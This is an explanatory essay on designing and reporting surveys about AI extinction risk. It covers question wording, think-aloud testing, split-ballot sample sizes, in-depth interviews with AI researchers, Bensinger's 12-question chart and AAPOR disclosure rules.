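Agree-or-disagree questions are usually a bad choice because people tend to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Pew Research Center notes that this agreement bias is stronger among people with less education, and stronger still when an interviewer is present. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9% of Americans in a 2023 survey agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Rethink Priorities estimated, also in 2023, that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. The 50-year limit explains some of the gap, and agreement bias may well explain more of it.

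It is better to make people choose between two opposing statements, such as "AI will probably cause human extinction" and "AI will probably not cause human extinction". The question should also avoid the ambiguous word "concerned".

Each question should cover only one outcome. The Harvard survey and AI Impacts both combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who thinks extinction is 2% likely and disempowerment 30% likely has to give one answer for both, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Researchers who need to compare their results with these older surveys have a good reason to keep the combined wording, but they can add a question about extinction alone after it.

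### Testing the questions on a few people

In *think-aloud testing*, a few people answer the draft questions while saying what they think each one means and how they reach their answer. AI Impacts tested its survey this way. If someone reads "Do you expect AI to kill everyone?" and says, "Well, not in my lifetime, so no," the researcher learns that the question needs a date. If someone else says, "I'm assuming they'll ban the really dangerous stuff," the question needs a condition, or an instruction to take everything into account.

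Five to ten testers will probably reveal the worst problems, though that number is a judgement. They should resemble the people who will take the survey, since someone who works on AI safety won't notice that "takeover" is a strange word. Researchers can also run a small trial with open questions and use the most common replies as the answer options in the main survey.

Think-aloud testing can show that people understand a question in different ways, but it can't show how much this changes the results.

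### The split-ballot experiment

Researchers measure the effect of a question's wording by giving two versions to randomly chosen halves of a sample. A large difference between the two halves' answers must then come from the wording.

In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. Support was 43% when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties".

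Most effects are smaller than 25 points, and small effects need large groups. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the share of people expected to give the answer in question, and *d* is the smallest difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. With a share near 40% and a difference of 5 points,

n = 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² = 1,536

or about 1,540 people per group.

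The 16 comes from the chance variation between groups and the error rates researchers accept. If each group has *n* people, the difference between their percentages typically varies by about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) through chance alone. Researchers usually want a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires the real difference to be about 2.8 times the typical chance variation. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which rounds to 16.

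Testing two wordings therefore takes about 3,080 people, slightly more than The Argument's whole poll. Public First's sample of 2,064, split in half, could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Detecting a difference half as big takes four times as many people. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the share of researchers answering 10% or more was 4 points higher for the question about losing control than for the general one. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 2,500 people per group, and its groups had 661 and 1,321.

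The formula assumes a yes-or-no result. Pollsters who weight their samples, so that some people's answers count for more than others', need larger groups. But if pollsters randomly vary both the wording of the question and whether it comes early or late, they can use all 3,080 people to measure each effect.

This kind of experiment can't show which wording is better. If "destroy humanity" gets 10 points more than "cause human extinction", the pollster still has to decide which event to ask about.

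### What longer interviews add

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes 11 such interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. Gates paid the researchers and explained some reasons to worry about advanced AI. The interviews were *semi-structured*, meaning that Gates had a list of questions but could skip some or ask follow-ups.

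One interview question was about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. A questionnaire that allowed only one answer would have hidden how unsettled these people were.

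The interviews also showed why people rejected the argument, which a percentage would not have revealed. Some thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or would catch it in testing. Others pointed out that humans don't reliably do what other people want either.

Learning this much takes a lot of work. At 40 to 60 minutes each, 97 interviews take 65 to 97 hours, and somebody then has to transcribe them and sort the answers into categories. Even one-line replies are slow to sort. O’Donovan and colleagues tried software on their 3,718 answers, found it unhelpful and sorted them by hand into 51 categories.

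The answers are also harder to compare. Gates asked 55 people whether they might work on AI alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. But Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so the share interested among all 97 people would probably have been lower. One person sorted most of the answers, and nobody checked all of that work.

Long interviews can also change the views they are supposed to measure. When Gates's project contacted people again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work as a result. To find out what people thought beforehand, researchers should record their answers before presenting any arguments.

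### Bensinger's chart

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who had run the 2021 survey of people working on AI risk, tried to get some of this detail without an interview by publishing a chart with 12 questions for people to fill in and share. For most questions, they mark one of five probabilities: below 1%, around 10%, around 50%, around 90% or above 99%. They can also mark the answers they think other reasonable, informed people might give.

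Wood (2023), in *Transcendent questions on the future of AI*, goes through most of the questions. They are about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, rather than AGI, which people define in many ways. People estimate whether anyone will build STEM+ AI by 2035 and by 2100. They then estimate whether AI systems would be *able* to disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, and separately whether they *would*. People also say whether they think governments will handle the risk reasonably, and whether it would be a tragedy never to build such AI. Wood particularly likes that ability and behaviour are separate questions. Of two people with the same low p(doom), one may think AI will be too weak to take over, while the other trusts it not to.

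A Taiwanese government minister who filled in the chart expected STEM+ AI to exist by 2035 but not by 2100. A reader took this for a contradiction. The minister explained that human scientists would improve so much with help from technology that AI would no longer be better than the best of them. Neither a single p(doom) nor the chart alone would have revealed this view.

The chart also confused some of the people who used it. One asked whether a friendly AI that takes charge and creates a good world has "disempowered" humanity. Another pointed out that "within 10 years AIs will be able to" could mean at some point during the ten years or at the end of them. Think-aloud testing would probably have caught both problems. The chart also has no box that exactly matches an estimate of 3% or 30%.

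Charts are easier to compare than interviews because everyone answers the same questions, and one reader built a spreadsheet to compare them. But *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls the chart too complex to serve as a regular measure of opinion, and suitable only for an occasional survey that takes some effort. That seems right for the public, but for two specialists in a debate, answering 12 questions is little work for finding out where they disagree.

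A sensible compromise is to interview a few dozen people at length to find out which reasons they give, and then use a short questionnaire to find out how common those reasons are. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with the alternatives.

### Reporting the answers

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research to publish, with their results, the exact wording of each question and its possible answers, along with anything respondents saw or heard beforehand that might have influenced them. Members must also publish the dates, how they found the respondents, whether they paid them, and how many people answered. The same rules cover the scripts of semi-structured interviews and the instructions given to a chatbot that conducts them. The code doesn't count answers invented by an AI system as a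 poll.

For questions about extinction, the full distribution of answers matters more than any average, and reporting it takes little space. Here is a made-up example: "We asked 1,600 adults, 'Do you expect AI to kill everyone by 2050?' Of the 1,540 who answered, 4% chose yes, 11% probably, 38% probably not, 35% no and 12% don't know." A reader can see that 15% expect extinction and 73% don't, and can check any headline that groups the answers differently. When people give percentages, the report should include how many answered 0%, how many answered exactly 50%, and the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

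The number who didn't answer needs just as much care. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4% for the same survey. The team wrote to 99,516 people, and the higher rate is based on the 7,595 who started the questionnaire. The lower rate includes only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. Publishing the counts lets readers work out either rate.

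Any condition should be in the same sentence as the result. "If companies carry on as they do now, Helen isn't sure that humanity will survive" keeps its condition when quoted. A condition stated two paragraphs earlier will be lost when someone copies the sentence. This advice is based on judgement and on what happened to Christiano's forecasts. The sentence should also include the deadline and the exact outcome.

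AAPOR expects its members to correct factual distortions of their data, including those by sponsors and clients. They should correct a public distortion somewhere as similar as possible to where the original results appeared. If a client turns "63% see at least a moderate risk" into "63% expect extinction", the pollster should say publicly that this is wrong.
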